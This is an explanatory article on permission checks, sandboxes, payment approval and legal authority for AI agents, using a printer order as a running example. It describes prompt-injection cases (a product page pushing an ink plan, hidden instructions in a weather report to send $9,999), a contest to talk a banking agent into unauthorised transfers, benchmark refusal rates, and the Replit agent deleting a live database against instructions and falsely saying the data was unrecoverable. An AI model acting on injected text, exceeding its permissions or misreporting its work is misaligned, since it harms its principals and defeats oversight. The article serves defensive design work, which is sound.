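# Software Permission Checks for AI Agents, and How They Relate to Legal Authority, Payment Approval and Operating-System Security

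## What permissions are involved when an AI agent acts?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a payment service. The task is set by the agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Unlike a conventional program, which follows steps that a programmer wrote in advance, an agent chooses its steps as it works, partly based on text it encounters along the way. It can therefore do something that nobody had in mind when the work began. It may then be unclear whether anyone permitted that action, and the question can have more than one answer.

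Four kinds of control can apply to an AI agent's action. A software permission check is code that allows, refuses or holds an action before it runs. A sandbox is a set of limits that an operating system or browser puts on what a running program can access. A payment system approves or declines a transfer of money. The law determines whether the principal authorised the act and who is responsible for it. Engineers, bankers and lawyers mean different things by an "authorised" action.

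One small purchase illustrates all four. A company tells its agent to buy a printer for at most $300 by Friday. The agent finds one for $280 and orders it. The offer comes with a 12-month ink subscription at $15 a month, which adds $180, for a total of $460. Nobody at the company mentioned ink. The agent stayed $20 under the limit if the $300 applied only to the price of the printer, but went $160 over if it applied to everything the company would spend.

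### How a model's output becomes a purchase

A language model produces output, and other software has to act on it. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, the developer specifies which operations exist and what inputs they take, and the model determines when to call them, but "the model never runs anything on its own". The ordinary software around the model, known as the harness, turns the request into an operation and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step.

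The request itself is a tool call. It has an identifier for matching the result to the request, the name of a tool, and an input that must fit a format the developer declared, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*. With an invented ordering tool, the printer purchase might look like this:

```
id:    call_0417
name:  place_order
input: { offer: "PRN-280-INK", quantity: 1, price_usd: 280 }
```

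The $15 a month appears nowhere in the call. It sits behind the offer number, in the shop's catalogue.

If the company has installed a software permission check, it runs before the harness carries out the request. The check compares the call with the policy, which is the set of written rules for this agent, and returns a verdict. In *Before the Tool Call* (2026), the verdict is allow, deny or escalate. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that every call needs its own decision, even if the agent was given a broad credential at the start of the task. The paper assumes that models are unreliable judges of their own permissions, though not that they are malicious, so it treats a model's choice of tool as a proposal.

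If the check allows the order, the harness starts a program, in this case a browser session, to visit the shop. The sandbox limits what that program can do, and whoever runs the machine sets those limits. For example, they might let the session reach the shop's address but not open the payroll folder.

To order on the company's account, the session must present a credential, which is a password, token or key that makes a service accept a request. Credentials contain very little information about the task. Surapani and colleagues point out that anyone who has a fixed secret key can use it, so the service cannot distinguish the intended agent from an intruder who copied the key. Tokens under OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant one service limited access to an account at another, are somewhat better because they come with scopes, such as permission to send email. But an ordinary scope does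 not record which email, to whom, or for what purpose. The shop therefore learns that the company's account is placing an order, but nothing about $300 or Friday.

The shop next requests payment, and the company's card issuer approves or declines the charge. Some newer payment schemes attach a mandate, a signed digital record of what the agent may buy. The law applies to the order as soon as the agent places it, but a court will normally consider the order only if the company and the shop have a dispute. The court may then ask whether the company authorized the order (actual authority) or only appeared to (apparent authority).

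| Control | Where it meets the printer order | Who runs it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software permission check | Between the tool call and its execution | The company, or the vendor of its agent software | May this call run? |
| Sandbox | Around the browser session that visits the shop | The operator of the machine, through the operating system or browser | What can this process reach? |
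| Payment approval | Between the shop's checkout and the company's money | The card issuer or payment provider | May this money move? |
| Law | The order as a whole, usually after a dispute | Courts | Does the order bind the company? |

Responsibility is split among several participants along this path. An office manager set the task, the model picked the offer, the harness held the login and the shop received the order. Surapani and colleagues divide such chains into five levels: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it hands work to, and the outside service. They call all five "principals", though lawyers use the word more narrowly for the party on whose behalf somebody acts. Authority should narrow as it passes down the chain; for example, a sub-agent that only compares printer prices doesn't need the company's card.

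An agent also needs separate permission each time it passes information to another system or party, so permission to read a document does not include permission to send it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that prepares a report from approved records and sends it to a named recipient. The assistant needs one permission to read the records and another to upload them to a hosted service for processing, because a second organisation then receives them. It needs a third to send the finished report.

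### Authentication, authorisation and approval

Authentication establishes who is making a request, while authorisation is the decision about what that party may do. Much of the confusion about agents comes from treating a successful login as permission. When an agent orders ink using a company's password, the shop has good evidence that the request comes from the company's account, but no evidence that the company wants ink. The company might authorise its purchasing agent to order office equipment up to $300, but the agent could use a valid login to request something the rule doesn't allow.

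Approval is narrower than either. Zhou and Zhang define it as an explicit confirmation, from the user or a designated reviewer, that permits a sensitive operation or expands what the agent may do. The scope of an approval depends on what the person saw when giving it. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a 2026 lecture on agent systems, says an approval should apply to one exact effect, never to a goal. In its design, software writes out the intended action in full, including targets, values and timing, and computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail changes. A person's approval is tied to that digest, expires after fifteen minutes and works only once. Just before execution, the software checks that the action and the conditions around it still match what the person reviewed.

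By that standard, the instruction "buy a printer for at most $300 by Friday" does not approve any particular order. A manager approves a particular order by clicking yes on a screen that lists the offer, the shop, and the price of $280 now plus $15 a month for a year. If the screen listed only "printer, $280", it would be much less clear what the manager had approved.

The lecture also separates approval from the tests that a request should pass before a person reviews it. These tests check whether the software can read the request's fields, whether the objects it names exist, and whether the agent may ask for this effect. The printer order could pass all three, since it is a well-formed request for a real offer from an agent with purchasing rights, even if no human has accepted it.

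### Ability, instruction and permission

In July 2025 the coding agent of the software company Replit erased a live database belonging to the business network SaaStr. According to UT Austin, this happened on day nine of an eleven-day build, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. The agent deleted records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies, then wrongly reported that nobody could recover the data. The instructions were text in a conversation, and no code enforced them. The agent's credential worked on both the test database and the live one.

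So an agent can be able to do what its principal told it not to do. The reverse happens too, when an agent has clear instructions and a service turns it away. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, offers a finer vocabulary, with four terms:

- *Capability* is what the system can do in general.
- *Operational feasibility* is whether a given request would technically go through now, given the state of accounts, platforms and resources.
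- *Effective authority* is the agent's standing permission at a given time, which may shrink or grow but never exceeds a ceiling that the principal declared.
- *Action authorisation* is the decision on one request, and it comes out as Permit, Deny, Hold (a required condition is still open) or Escalate (somebody with the power to decide must step in).

A request *q* is eligible to run at time *t* only if Authorize(*q*, *t*) = Permit and Feasible(*q*) is true, and neither condition implies the other. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent with standing permission to place orders of up to $10,000. An $8,000 order is within the limit but gets a Hold because company policy requires a compliance clearance for that order, which has not arrived. If the compliance office grants and later withdraws the clearance, the decision becomes Deny. The agent's standing permission stays the same throughout.

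The four terms do not include instruction. In this scheme, what the principal said matters only once somebody has turned it into a ceiling or a rule, and the printer order shows how much of the meaning can be lost in that step. The instruction was to buy a printer for at most $300. The order was feasible because the login worked, the card had funds and the offer was in stock. Whether the agent had authority to place it depends on how the company wrote its ceiling. Even "$300 per order" does not settle the question until someone decides whether a year of ink counts towards the order's value.

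An agent can also have permission for an action that its principal did not request but something else prompted. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes between whether a credential may call a function, which a service's gateway usually checks, and whether the user's current request justifies the call. For example, a user asks for a summary, and a line in a retrieved document leads the model to propose exporting the data. If the credential covers both functions, a check on the credential alone will allow the export.

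Permissions can also become outdated. In an example Shajari takes from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, a procurement agent obtains authorisation for a purchase, the user's spending limit then drops, and the purchase still goes ahead on the old token. Shajari proposes numbering each version of the agent's authority and rejecting any request that carries an out-of-date number. The evidence for this mechanism is still thin, consisting of scripted scenarios with a simulated broker in a single domain, but the distinctions do not depend on it.

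Companies have rarely needed to spell all this out for human staff. An employee who is able and formally entitled to place an order may still hold back because something about it looks wrong. A buyer who noticed the ink subscription might well have asked about it. Professional duty, supervision and the prospect of losing one's job encourage this caution. Shajari argues that agents do not inherit it, and that some of these safeguards, such as a second person's approval, can be written into code while others have no obvious equivalent. If that is right, written permissions have to set limits that companies used to leave to custom.

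### Least privilege, the reference monitor and the confused deputy

Computer scientists met versions of these problems half a century ago, when many users began to share one machine. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error, and it shortens the list of programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege. In the paper's airline example, a reservation clerk may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names the clerk can supply, but may not print the passenger list, so a police request for the list goes to the right level of management. For the printer, least privilege would mean a shop login that can only order office equipment.

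The principle is harder to apply to agents because the privileges an agent needs depend on a plan that does not yet exist when the company hands over the task. Zhou and Zhang observe that different ways of reaching the same goal may need different resources. The company may therefore grant too little access for the agent to find a good printer, or so much that it exposes accounts the agent never needed. Saltzer and Schroeder did not expect software to provide all the protection, and allowed that "contracts, ignorance, or barbed wire fences" might supply some of it.

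The reference monitor comes from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer and feared a malicious user with a legitimate account. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, describes a mechanism that compares every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs with a list of what that user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

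- It must be tamperproof, since a check that the user can alter protects nothing.
- It must always run. If some programs escape it, they become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson's example of failure is the Honeywell 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, but programs relied on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off. The operating system was not an adequate monitor itself, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify and security testers had broken into it several times.

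The same requirements apply to a purchase check in an agent's harness. The check is not tamperproof if the agent can edit the file that holds the spending rules, and it does not always run if the agent can write a script that places orders with the same login. UT Austin similarly warns students that a scheduled program bypasses the harness's permission rules when it calls an outside service directly.

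The third idea is that a program can misuse its authority without anyone having broken in. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in its own directory, which held usage statistics and the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user entered the billing file's name. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing records were lost.

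Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from both the user and Tymshare, with no way to indicate which one it was using for a given write. Checking for forbidden file names would not have helped for long, since the directory held other sensitive files and more could be added. Hardy prefers a solution based on capabilities, a term he uses differently from Shajari. In Hardy's sense, a capability is an unforgeable token that identifies an object and carries the right to use it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user without one for the billing file could not send output there.

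An agent that shops on the web is in much the same position as the compiler. Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection, which means planting text where an agent will read it in order to steer its actions, as a form of the confused deputy. Suppose the printer's product page carried a line telling AI shopping assistants that the ink plan is compulsory. The agent has some authority to spend the company's money, which the seller lacks. If the agent believes the line, the shop receives an order placed under a valid login from the company's own account, and nothing in the order shows who prompted the ink purchase.

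## How does a software check decide whether an agent's action may run?

A valid login does not show whether the company wanted the ink, so a software permission check has to examine the order itself. Most recent designs intercept the tool call, convert it to a standard form, look up the agent and its rules, decide whether to allow the call, record the decision, and then release or block the call.

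### From tool call to verdict

*Before the Tool Call* puts the check in a hook, which is code that the agent framework runs before each tool call while the call waits. Because the hook runs outside the model, text that causes the model to request a payment does not disable the check. The paper presents an open specification, the Open Agent Passport, with versions for Claude Code, Cursor, LangChain and other frameworks.

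The call then needs a standard form, because a model can request the same action in many ways. In *Faramesh*, Fatmi (2026) gives the example of deploying a payments service to production, which an agent might request in a plain sentence or in either of two structured calls with different field names. Fatmi's software converts all three into the same record, with set fields for the actor, operation, resource, parameters and scale of impact, and computes a digest of that record. A rule about production deployments then applies however the request was worded.

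*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) adds a field for the document or web page that most directly led the agent to propose the action. Under this scheme, a product page may supply information, such as a price or a part number, but never permission. A check could use this field to treat an ink order prompted by the seller's page differently from one prompted by the office manager.

Conversion can also lose information. If a record has fields only for item, seller and price, it describes the printer order as a $280 purchase, and the rules that use the record can't account for the $180 in later ink charges. The same problem occurs if the record has a field for later charges but the field defaults to zero when the agent leaves it empty.

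Next, the check identifies the agent and finds its rules. In the Open Agent Passport, the passport is a signed file that lists what one agent may do and within what limits. The paper's sample passport allows fetching web pages, reading files and charging payments of up to $5,000 each. The rules come in policy packs, one for each kind of action. A pack states which fields a request must contain and which conditions lead to a refusal.

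### The decision function and its five properties

*Before the Tool Call* writes the decision as a function:

authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

T is the tool call, P the agent's passport and Π the policy pack. D is the decision, which is allow, deny or escalate, and L is a signed log entry. The published algorithm works through the following steps and stops at the first one that produces a decision:

1. If the passport is not active, deny.
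2. If the passport does not list this kind of action, deny.
3. If no policy pack covers the action, deny.
4. If nobody has verified the agent's owner thoroughly enough for this pack, deny.
5. If any refusal condition in the pack is true, deny and give the reason.
6. If the passport requires approval, escalate.
7. Otherwise, allow.

The paper requires five properties of such a function:

- *Determinism.* The same inputs always give the same decision, so no language model takes part in it.
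- *Completeness.* Every valid combination of inputs gets a decision.
- *Fail-closed.* An invalid, expired or suspended passport, or an unavailable policy, leads to a denial.
- *Non-bypassability.* The call cannot run unless the decision is allow.
- *Auditability.* Every decision produces a signed record.

The first three properties follow from the algorithm itself. Its rules contain only comparisons and tests of whether a value is on a list, with no loops or outside lookups, so the evaluation always finishes. Auditability holds because every branch signs a log entry. The paper derives non-bypassability, however, from the assumption that the framework always calls the hook, and acknowledges that the algorithm alone cannot prove this.

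Fatmi assigns part of the checking to the program that carries out the action. That program must refuse any request without a signed permit, and each permit is valid only for the digest of one action. An agent that reaches the program by another route still needs a permit. This works only for programs that the company can modify or wrap. It doesn't cover a shop's public checkout, which will accept an order from any browser session with a valid login.

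Each of Fatmi's log entries holds a digest of the action, the policy version, a digest of the relevant circumstances (such as spending so far), the decision and a link to the previous entry. If the company also has the underlying data, it can run last month's orders through a stricter policy to see which ones that policy would have stopped. The entries are evidence of what the check decided but do not show what the shop then did.

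Permission checks take little time. The Open Agent Passport's hosted service took a median of 53 milliseconds to reach a decision, excluding network time, and Fatmi measured a median of about 2 milliseconds on a single workstation.

### The printer order under a written rule

The office manager's instruction might become this rule:

```
applies to:  place_order
required:    category, price_usd, order_date
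deny if:     category is not office equipment
deny if:     price_usd is more than 300
deny if:     order_date is after Friday
otherwise:   allow
```

The manager's "by Friday" could have meant delivery, but the rule tests only when the order is placed. The printer order passes all three conditions because it is for office equipment, it costs $280 and the agent places it in time. The subscription also passes, because no condition mentions it. The check has worked correctly, and the company owes $460.

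A better rule covers recurring charges:

```
required:    category, price_usd, monthly_usd, months,
             order_date
total_usd:   price_usd + monthly_usd × months
deny if:     category is not office equipment
deny if:     price_usd is more than 300
deny if:     order_date is after Friday
hold if:     total_usd is more than 300
otherwise:   allow
```

The total is now $280 + $15 × 12 = $460, so the check holds the order for a person to review. Holding the order is better than denying it here, because the manager never said whether ink counted towards the limit.

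The new rule works only if the values it receives are correct. If the agent leaves out a required field, a check like the Open Agent Passport refuses the call as incomplete. But an agent that overlooked the subscription may enter zero for the monthly charge, and the order passes again. It would be safer for ordinary software to copy the charges from the shop's checkout data, if the shop provides them in a form that software can read.

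### Holding an action for a person

Designers disagree about what a hold should do. In the algorithm from *Before the Tool Call*, a policy rule can only deny an order. A setting in the agent's passport triggers the hold, after the order has passed every rule. A company could therefore make all of an agent's otherwise acceptable orders wait, but it could not write a rule that holds only orders with a subscription. The reference software does not yet implement the hold, so companies that need human approval have to build it into their own applications.

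Fatmi's version, called defer, is more detailed. When a person approves a deferred action, the software adds the approval to the facts on record and evaluates the same action again, so the approval alone does not let the action run. Suppose the manager approves the $460 order on Thursday afternoon, but the finance department banned subscriptions that morning. The second evaluation applies the new policy and refuses the order. If the shop has meanwhile raised the price, the order has a different digest and the old approval does not cover it.

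AIRGuard has seven outcomes: allow, audit, ask, inspect, sandbox, quarantine and block. For example, it can read a script before running it, or run it inside a sandbox. Qin and colleagues add a risk estimate for sensitive actions, which may make the outcome stricter but may never permit an action the agent had no authority to take. The estimate is a judgement and can be wrong. This restriction limits the effect of a mistake, which might delay an action or let through one that the agent already had authority to take.

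### Checks that remember earlier actions

Splitting a purchase easily defeats a check that looks at one call at a time. Suppose a shop sells a $540 office machine in two parts, a printer for $280 and a scanning unit for $260. Each order is below the $300 limit, so both pass. *Before the Tool Call* acknowledges this weakness, which bankers call structuring when customers split transfers to stay under a limit. Its sample passport lists a daily cap of $25,000, but a rule without access to outside records can't enforce that cap unless something else supplies the day's total.

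Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, describes a check that keeps a history of requests and refusals. It gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100. A payment starts at 35 points. A sensitive account adds 15 and a restricted one 45, a request from outside the company network adds 20, and repeated requests or recent refusals add more. Under the standard settings, the check approves requests that score up to 39, holds those from 40 to 69 for review, and refuses those that score higher. After three refusals within ten minutes, it temporarily blocks the agent, whatever the agent requests next.

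Fernandez tested the effect of memory with 500 payment requests, each with a score of 35, which was acceptable on its own. A check with the same scoring but no memory approved all 500. The version with memory let only 2 run without review. It began holding requests after three actions and refusing them after eleven.

The two-part purchase would still go through because the protocol, as Fernandez describes it, counts similar requests without adding up their amounts, and it allows two. It would be better at stopping six $90 orders in quick succession. The counts are also separate for each agent and each resource. In another of Fernandez's experiments, each additional agent working on a shared resource added two approved actions, so an agent that could recruit helpers could get more actions approved. The protocol counts each resource separately because an earlier version pooled all of an agent's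 requests, and frequent harmless work in one area led it to refuse unrelated payments.

For the split purchase, the company needs a running total:

allow only if spent so far + total of this order ≤ $300

The first part brings the total to $280 and the second would bring it to $540, so the check stops the second. Fatmi lists cumulative spending limits like this one among the rules a policy may contain. If the agent submits both orders at the same moment, two copies of the check may each find that the company has spent nothing and allow both. Fernandez therefore assumes a ledger in which reading the history, deciding and recording the result are a single step that no other request can interrupt.

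Keeping a record of past actions also helps prevent accidental repeats. An agent that gets no reply from a shop may try again and buy a second printer. Fatmi's software records the digest of each completed action and blocks any repeat, even an intended one, unless the policy allows it. In a test with a million copies of one request across 64 parallel workers, no action ran twice.

### Carrying delegated power in a credential

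The agent might hand part of the job to a sub-agent, which then needs some proof of what it may do. Ordinary OAuth scopes are too general for this. Fernandez's protocol uses a more specific credential called a capability token. For the printer, its main contents might be:

```
issued by:     the company
held by:       purchasing agent
may:           place orders
on:            office supplies account
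expires:       Friday, 17:00
may delegate:  yes, one level down
parent token:  none
signature:     (company's digital signature)
```

When the purchasing agent delegates, it issues a new token that contains a digest of the agent's own token. Anyone who receives the new token can follow the chain back to the company and confirm that no token grants more than the one before it. The chain may not exceed the stated depth, and cancelling one token cancels all those below it. To use a token, the holder must sign a fresh random challenge with a private key within 30 seconds, so a copied token is useless without the key.

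The token's standard fields do not include an amount, so a policy still has to set the $300 limit. The Open Agent Passport includes spending limits, but its first version has no formal way to delegate. A company that wants to pass on "up to $300, and no further" would have to combine features of both.

### The non-amplification theorem

If each permission in a chain narrows the one before it, no action by an agent should exceed what its user granted. Zhang and Zhang (2026) prove a version of this in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* for agents that change while they work, for instance by gaining tools, storing memories or creating sub-agents.

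Their model describes everything in terms of effects, meaning changes in the outside world that the company wants to control. The user's grant fixes a ceiling *B*, the set of effects that the agent may ever cause under that grant. At time *t* the agent has an active authority *P*ₜ, which may be smaller. When it proposes an action *a*, Req(*a*) is the set of effects that the monitor (the check) takes the action to be requesting. Eff(*S*, *a*) is the set of effects that actually occur when the action runs in state *S*. The monitor admits the action only if Req(*a*) ⊆ *P*ₜ, along with some further conditions. The theorem makes four assumptions:

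- Every protected effect passes through the monitor.
- The request covers everything that will happen: Eff(*S*, *a*) ⊆ Req(*a*).
- All active authority, including any that the agent has delegated, lies within a ceiling that the user issued.
- The agent cannot control the monitor.

It follows that every protected effect belongs to at least one ceiling issued by the user. The proof is a single chain. For any action that the monitor admits,

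Eff(*S*, *a*) ⊆ Req(*a*) ⊆ *P*ₜ ⊆ *B*

The first step follows from the second assumption, the middle step from the monitor's own test, and the last step from the third assumption. Every protected effect passes through the monitor, so the chain applies to all such effects, and delegated authority is subject to the same containment.

The proof is short because it relies heavily on its assumptions. The second is the hardest to satisfy, as the printer order shows. Let *B* contain purchases of office equipment that commit the company to at most $300. A check that takes the price from the tool call treats the request as a $280 purchase, which is inside *B*, but the actual effect is a $460 commitment, which is outside. The second assumption is therefore false, and the theorem's guarantee does not apply. Zhang and Zhang accept that this assumption needs a concrete enforcement mechanism, and suggest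 several, such as intercepting operating-system calls or routing tools through a proxy.

The theorem also applies to each effect separately. Two $280 purchases can each belong to *B* even though they cost $560 together, so a limit on total spending has to be a separate condition. The theorem does not establish that an action serves the user's purpose, either.

A company might raise its agent's spending limit from $300 to $1,000 after twenty purchases without a complaint. If the agent can build that record by itself, the company's guaranteed limit was $1,000 from the first day, because an attacker who controls the agent could behave well for twenty purchases. Zhang and Zhang conclude that good performance may decide how much of the guaranteed limit the agent can currently use, but must never raise that limit. To guarantee a lower limit, the company has to make the increase depend on something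 the agent can't control, such as a signature from the finance department. They note that Progent, another system for restricting tool calls, similarly lets a policy become narrower automatically but requires approval to widen it.

A grant can also be suspended while the ceiling stays the same. In Zhang and Zhang's design, each grant lists the kinds of change after which it remains valid, and the monitor suspends the grant after any other kind. Going from browsing to buying may trigger a suspension, even if the agent's model and tools stay the same. The paper has no experiments, so it is unclear how often suspensions would interrupt useful work.

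### What the tests found

*Before the Tool Call* reports on a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. By March 2026 the contest had produced 1,151 sessions and 4,437 decisions by the check. On the easiest level, which had high limits and no restriction on recipients, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. On the hardest level, none of the 879 attempts succeeded, and nobody claimed the $5,000 prize.

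The 0% result is limited evidence of how well the check works. The paper describes the hardest level's policy as granting no capabilities and a limit of $0, but says elsewhere that the policy allowed transfers to approved recipients. Under the first description, no transfer could have passed, whatever the attackers did. The contest did not measure how many legitimate transfers the policy would have stopped. Players also chose their own levels, and the paper's author founded the company that makes the check. More usefully, players repeatedly persuaded the model to request a forbidden transfer and the check still refused it, which shows that persuading the model is not enough to change the verdict.

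Qin and colleagues tested how AIRGuard affects both attacks and legitimate tasks by running four models with and without it on two sets of tasks. AgentTrap has 91 attacks delivered through add-on skills and helper files, and 50 legitimate tasks. DTAP-150 has 100 malicious tasks and 50 legitimate ones in areas such as finance, law and coding. A language model judged which legitimate tasks the agent had wrongly refused or treated as malicious. Each cell gives the result without AIRGuard, then with it.

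| Tasks and model | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTAP-150, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% → 6% | 94% → 76% | 0% → 18% |
| DTAP-150, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% → 1% | 90% → 72% | 0% → 18% |
| DTAP-150, GPT-5.4-mini | 22% → 4% | 86% → 75% | 0% → 6% |
| DTAP-150, GPT-5.3-codex | 27% → 3% | 90% → 78% | 0% → 8% |
| AgentTrap, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9% → 3.3% | 88% → 84% | 0% → 4% |
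| AgentTrap, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.3% → 5.5% | 88% → 84% | 4% → 4% |
| AgentTrap, GPT-5.4-mini | 13.2% → 8.8% | 94% → 90% | 0% → 2% |
| AgentTrap, GPT-5.3-codex | 63.7% → 9.9% | 94% → 94% | 0% → 4% |

AIRGuard reduced successful attacks in every reported comparison, but its effect on legitimate work varied widely. With Sonnet on DTAP-150, 6 fewer of the 100 attacks succeeded, but the agent also completed 9 fewer of the 50 legitimate tasks. A company whose agent is rarely attacked might reasonably decide against using AIRGuard on those results. With GPT-5.3-codex on AgentTrap, successful attacks fell from 63.7% to 9.9% with no loss of completed work. Agents using two other defences, ARGUS and MELON, completed fewer legitimate DTAP-150 tasks than those using AIRGuard with all four models. With Haiku, the completion rates were 52% for ARGUS and 42% for MELON.

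Some of the lost work probably comes from coarse permissions. In several of the cases the paper describes in detail, AIRGuard stopped the attack because the agent had no permission to run any script, a rule that also blocks useful scripts. The attacks that still succeeded were mostly ones AIRGuard failed to recognise as harmful before the decisive step.

Qin and colleagues also tested whether giving the model the policy as text would be enough. With GPT-5.4-mini on DTAP-150, this lowered successful attacks from 22% to 17% and left completed tasks at 86%. Enforcing the policy in code lowered successful attacks to 4%, but also lowered completed tasks to 75%. The small effect of written instructions on attacks fits the Replit case, where the agent made changes despite being told to change nothing.

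A small demonstration by Fernandez includes a wrongful refusal. A weather report contained hidden instructions to send $9,999 to an attacker. The model, DeepSeek-R1 8B, tried to obey twice, and the check refused both times. The check then refused a legitimate transfer of $50 to a savings account, because the demonstration classed every transfer as restricted and the score did not depend on the amount. Because this was the third refusal, the check locked the agent out for five minutes.

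### What the check does not claim

Fatmi says explicitly that a correct check does not guarantee that the policy is right. Because the check is deterministic, the first printer rule above will approve the ink subscription every time, whichever agent proposes it.

Fatmi's check does not guarantee that the standard record describes the action accurately. It can establish that "buy a printer for $280" satisfies the rules, but not that the shop will charge only $280. Fatmi also argues that the check cannot assess the agent's reasons, because it uses only the record, the policy and the current circumstances. If two different intentions produce the same record, the decision under the same policy and circumstances must be the same for both. An agent that orders ink because the office has run out would get the same result as one that orders it because of an instruction on a web page. AIRGuard's extra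 field for the source of the idea gives the check more information, but somebody has to identify that source correctly, and a trustworthy source can still be mistaken.

Fatmi's guarantees also don't cover malicious people, including operators who install unsafe policies or approve harmful actions. The paper counts policy authors among the parts of the system that may be faulty or hostile. Fatmi does not discuss whether an author was entitled to write a rule, but it follows that the check cannot establish this. If the company lets office managers spend no more than $100 without a second signature, but the manager writes a $300 limit into the agent's policy anyway, the check will allow a $280 printer. Its signed record will accurately show that the order complied with the policy.

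## What do operating-system and browser sandboxes stop, and what can they not judge?

A software permission check evaluates a description of an action, which may be incomplete, while an operating system controls the running program itself. If the company's agent starts a program to visit the printer shop, the operating system can keep that program out of the payroll folder, even if the tool call didn't mention payroll. But the operating system has no information about printers or prices, so it cannot detect the ink subscription.

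### How an operating system confines a program

A running program, or process, can do arithmetic by itself, but it must make a system call to read a disk or use a network. A system call is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The processor enforces this by running the kernel at a privileged level, known as ring 0 on many chips, and ordinary programs at a level where the instructions that control hardware do not work. The kernel can therefore confine a process by refusing some of its system calls.

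The oldest limits are user accounts and file permissions. Every process runs under an account, and every file has an owner and settings for who may read, change or run it. An agent normally runs under the account of the person who started it, so if the office manager starts the agent and can open the payroll folder, the agent can too. The company could instead give the agent its own account, with access only to the purchasing folder.

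Namespaces, a feature of Linux, let the kernel give a process its own private set of folders, processes or network connections. If that set has no outside connection, the process cannot contact the shop. Containers, a common way to package and run software, combine namespaces with limits on memory and processor time.

A system-call filter restricts which kinds of request a process may make to the kernel. Linux's version, seccomp, examines the type of call and its numeric values but cannot read file names, so it can stop a process from opening files in general but cannot single out the payroll file. Its main use is to block calls that a program rarely needs and that might expose a flaw in the kernel.

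Network rules allow or block connections by address and port. Large websites use many addresses and often share them with other sites, so sandboxes for agents may send traffic through a proxy, a program that checks the site's name instead.

All these limits depend on one kernel, and a flaw in it could defeat several of them at once. A virtual machine runs a second operating system, with its own kernel, on simulated hardware. A program that breaks through that kernel still has to escape the virtual machine. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends running agent workloads in isolated environments such as virtual machines and giving separate environments to users who must not share data.

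Most of these restrictions also apply to any program that a confined process starts. This matters for agents, which often write a script and then run it.

### What Claude Code and Codex restrict by default

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents that write and run software on a developer's computer. They use many of the same operating-system features but have different defaults. The Codex column below is based on OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of June 2026.

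| | Claude Code | Codex, on the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at first start | Off | On |
| What the sandbox covers | Shell commands and the programs they start | Commands the model generates and the programs they start |
| Where a command may write | Working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user added | Current workspace, which includes temporary folders |
| Network | No sites allowed at first, and each new one needs a decision | Off |
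| macOS | Seatbelt, the system's built-in sandbox | Seatbelt |
| Linux | bubblewrap, which sets up namespaces, with an optional seccomp filter | bubblewrap and seccomp |
| Windows | No native sandbox, but the Linux version works inside WSL2 | A native sandbox, or the Linux version inside WSL2 |

The network row describes Claude Code after the user has turned the sandbox on. Even then, the sandbox covers only shell commands, the text commands a person could type into a terminal. Claude Code's built-in tools for files and web pages follow its permission rules instead, and connected tool servers on the same machine run with the user's full access. By default, sandboxed commands can also read almost every file on the computer, including those that hold credentials. To put everything inside one boundary, Anthropic's *sandbox environments* recommends running the whole agent in a container or a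 separate sandbox program.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code applies permission rules before a command runs, based on the command's text, while the operating system enforces the sandbox as the command runs. The sandbox's limits therefore hold even if the command does more than its name suggests.

A sandbox should also prevent the agent from changing the sandbox's settings. Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to the agent's configuration files, even inside folders where commands may otherwise write, and Codex makes its configuration folder read-only. By default, though, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox if the sandbox cannot start. Companies that require the sandbox can change a setting so that Claude Code will not start without it.

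According to OpenAI's *running codex safely*, the company limits its own staff to the two sandbox modes that restrict writing. Its network policy allows expected sites, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

Suppose the company's agent tried to order the printer with a script inside one of these sandboxes. Under Codex's defaults, the script could not reach the shop until somebody approved network access. In Claude Code's ordinary interactive mode, with the sandbox on, the user would see a prompt about the shop's web address. Neither approval request would show whether the order included an ink subscription. Once the user agrees, Claude Code's proxy checks the site name on each connection but does not decrypt the traffic by default, so it would let the order through with or without the subscription.

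An experimental setting lets the proxy decrypt traffic, mainly to protect credentials. The command receives a placeholder instead of the real password or key, and the proxy inserts the real one only in requests to approved sites. An attacker who copies the placeholder cannot use it elsewhere.

### What the "Ring-0 by Default" study found

These sandboxes form a boundary around the agent, or around some of its commands. In *Ring-0 by Default* (October 2026), Li, Huang and colleagues examined the protections inside that boundary. They argue that a coding agent now does much of the work of an operating system. It shares files, processes and network connections among several activities, controls access through a fixed set of tools, and keeps notes and settings that affect later sessions. An operating system designed to withstand hostile programs protects those activities from one another, so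 the researchers examined which of these protections agents also have.

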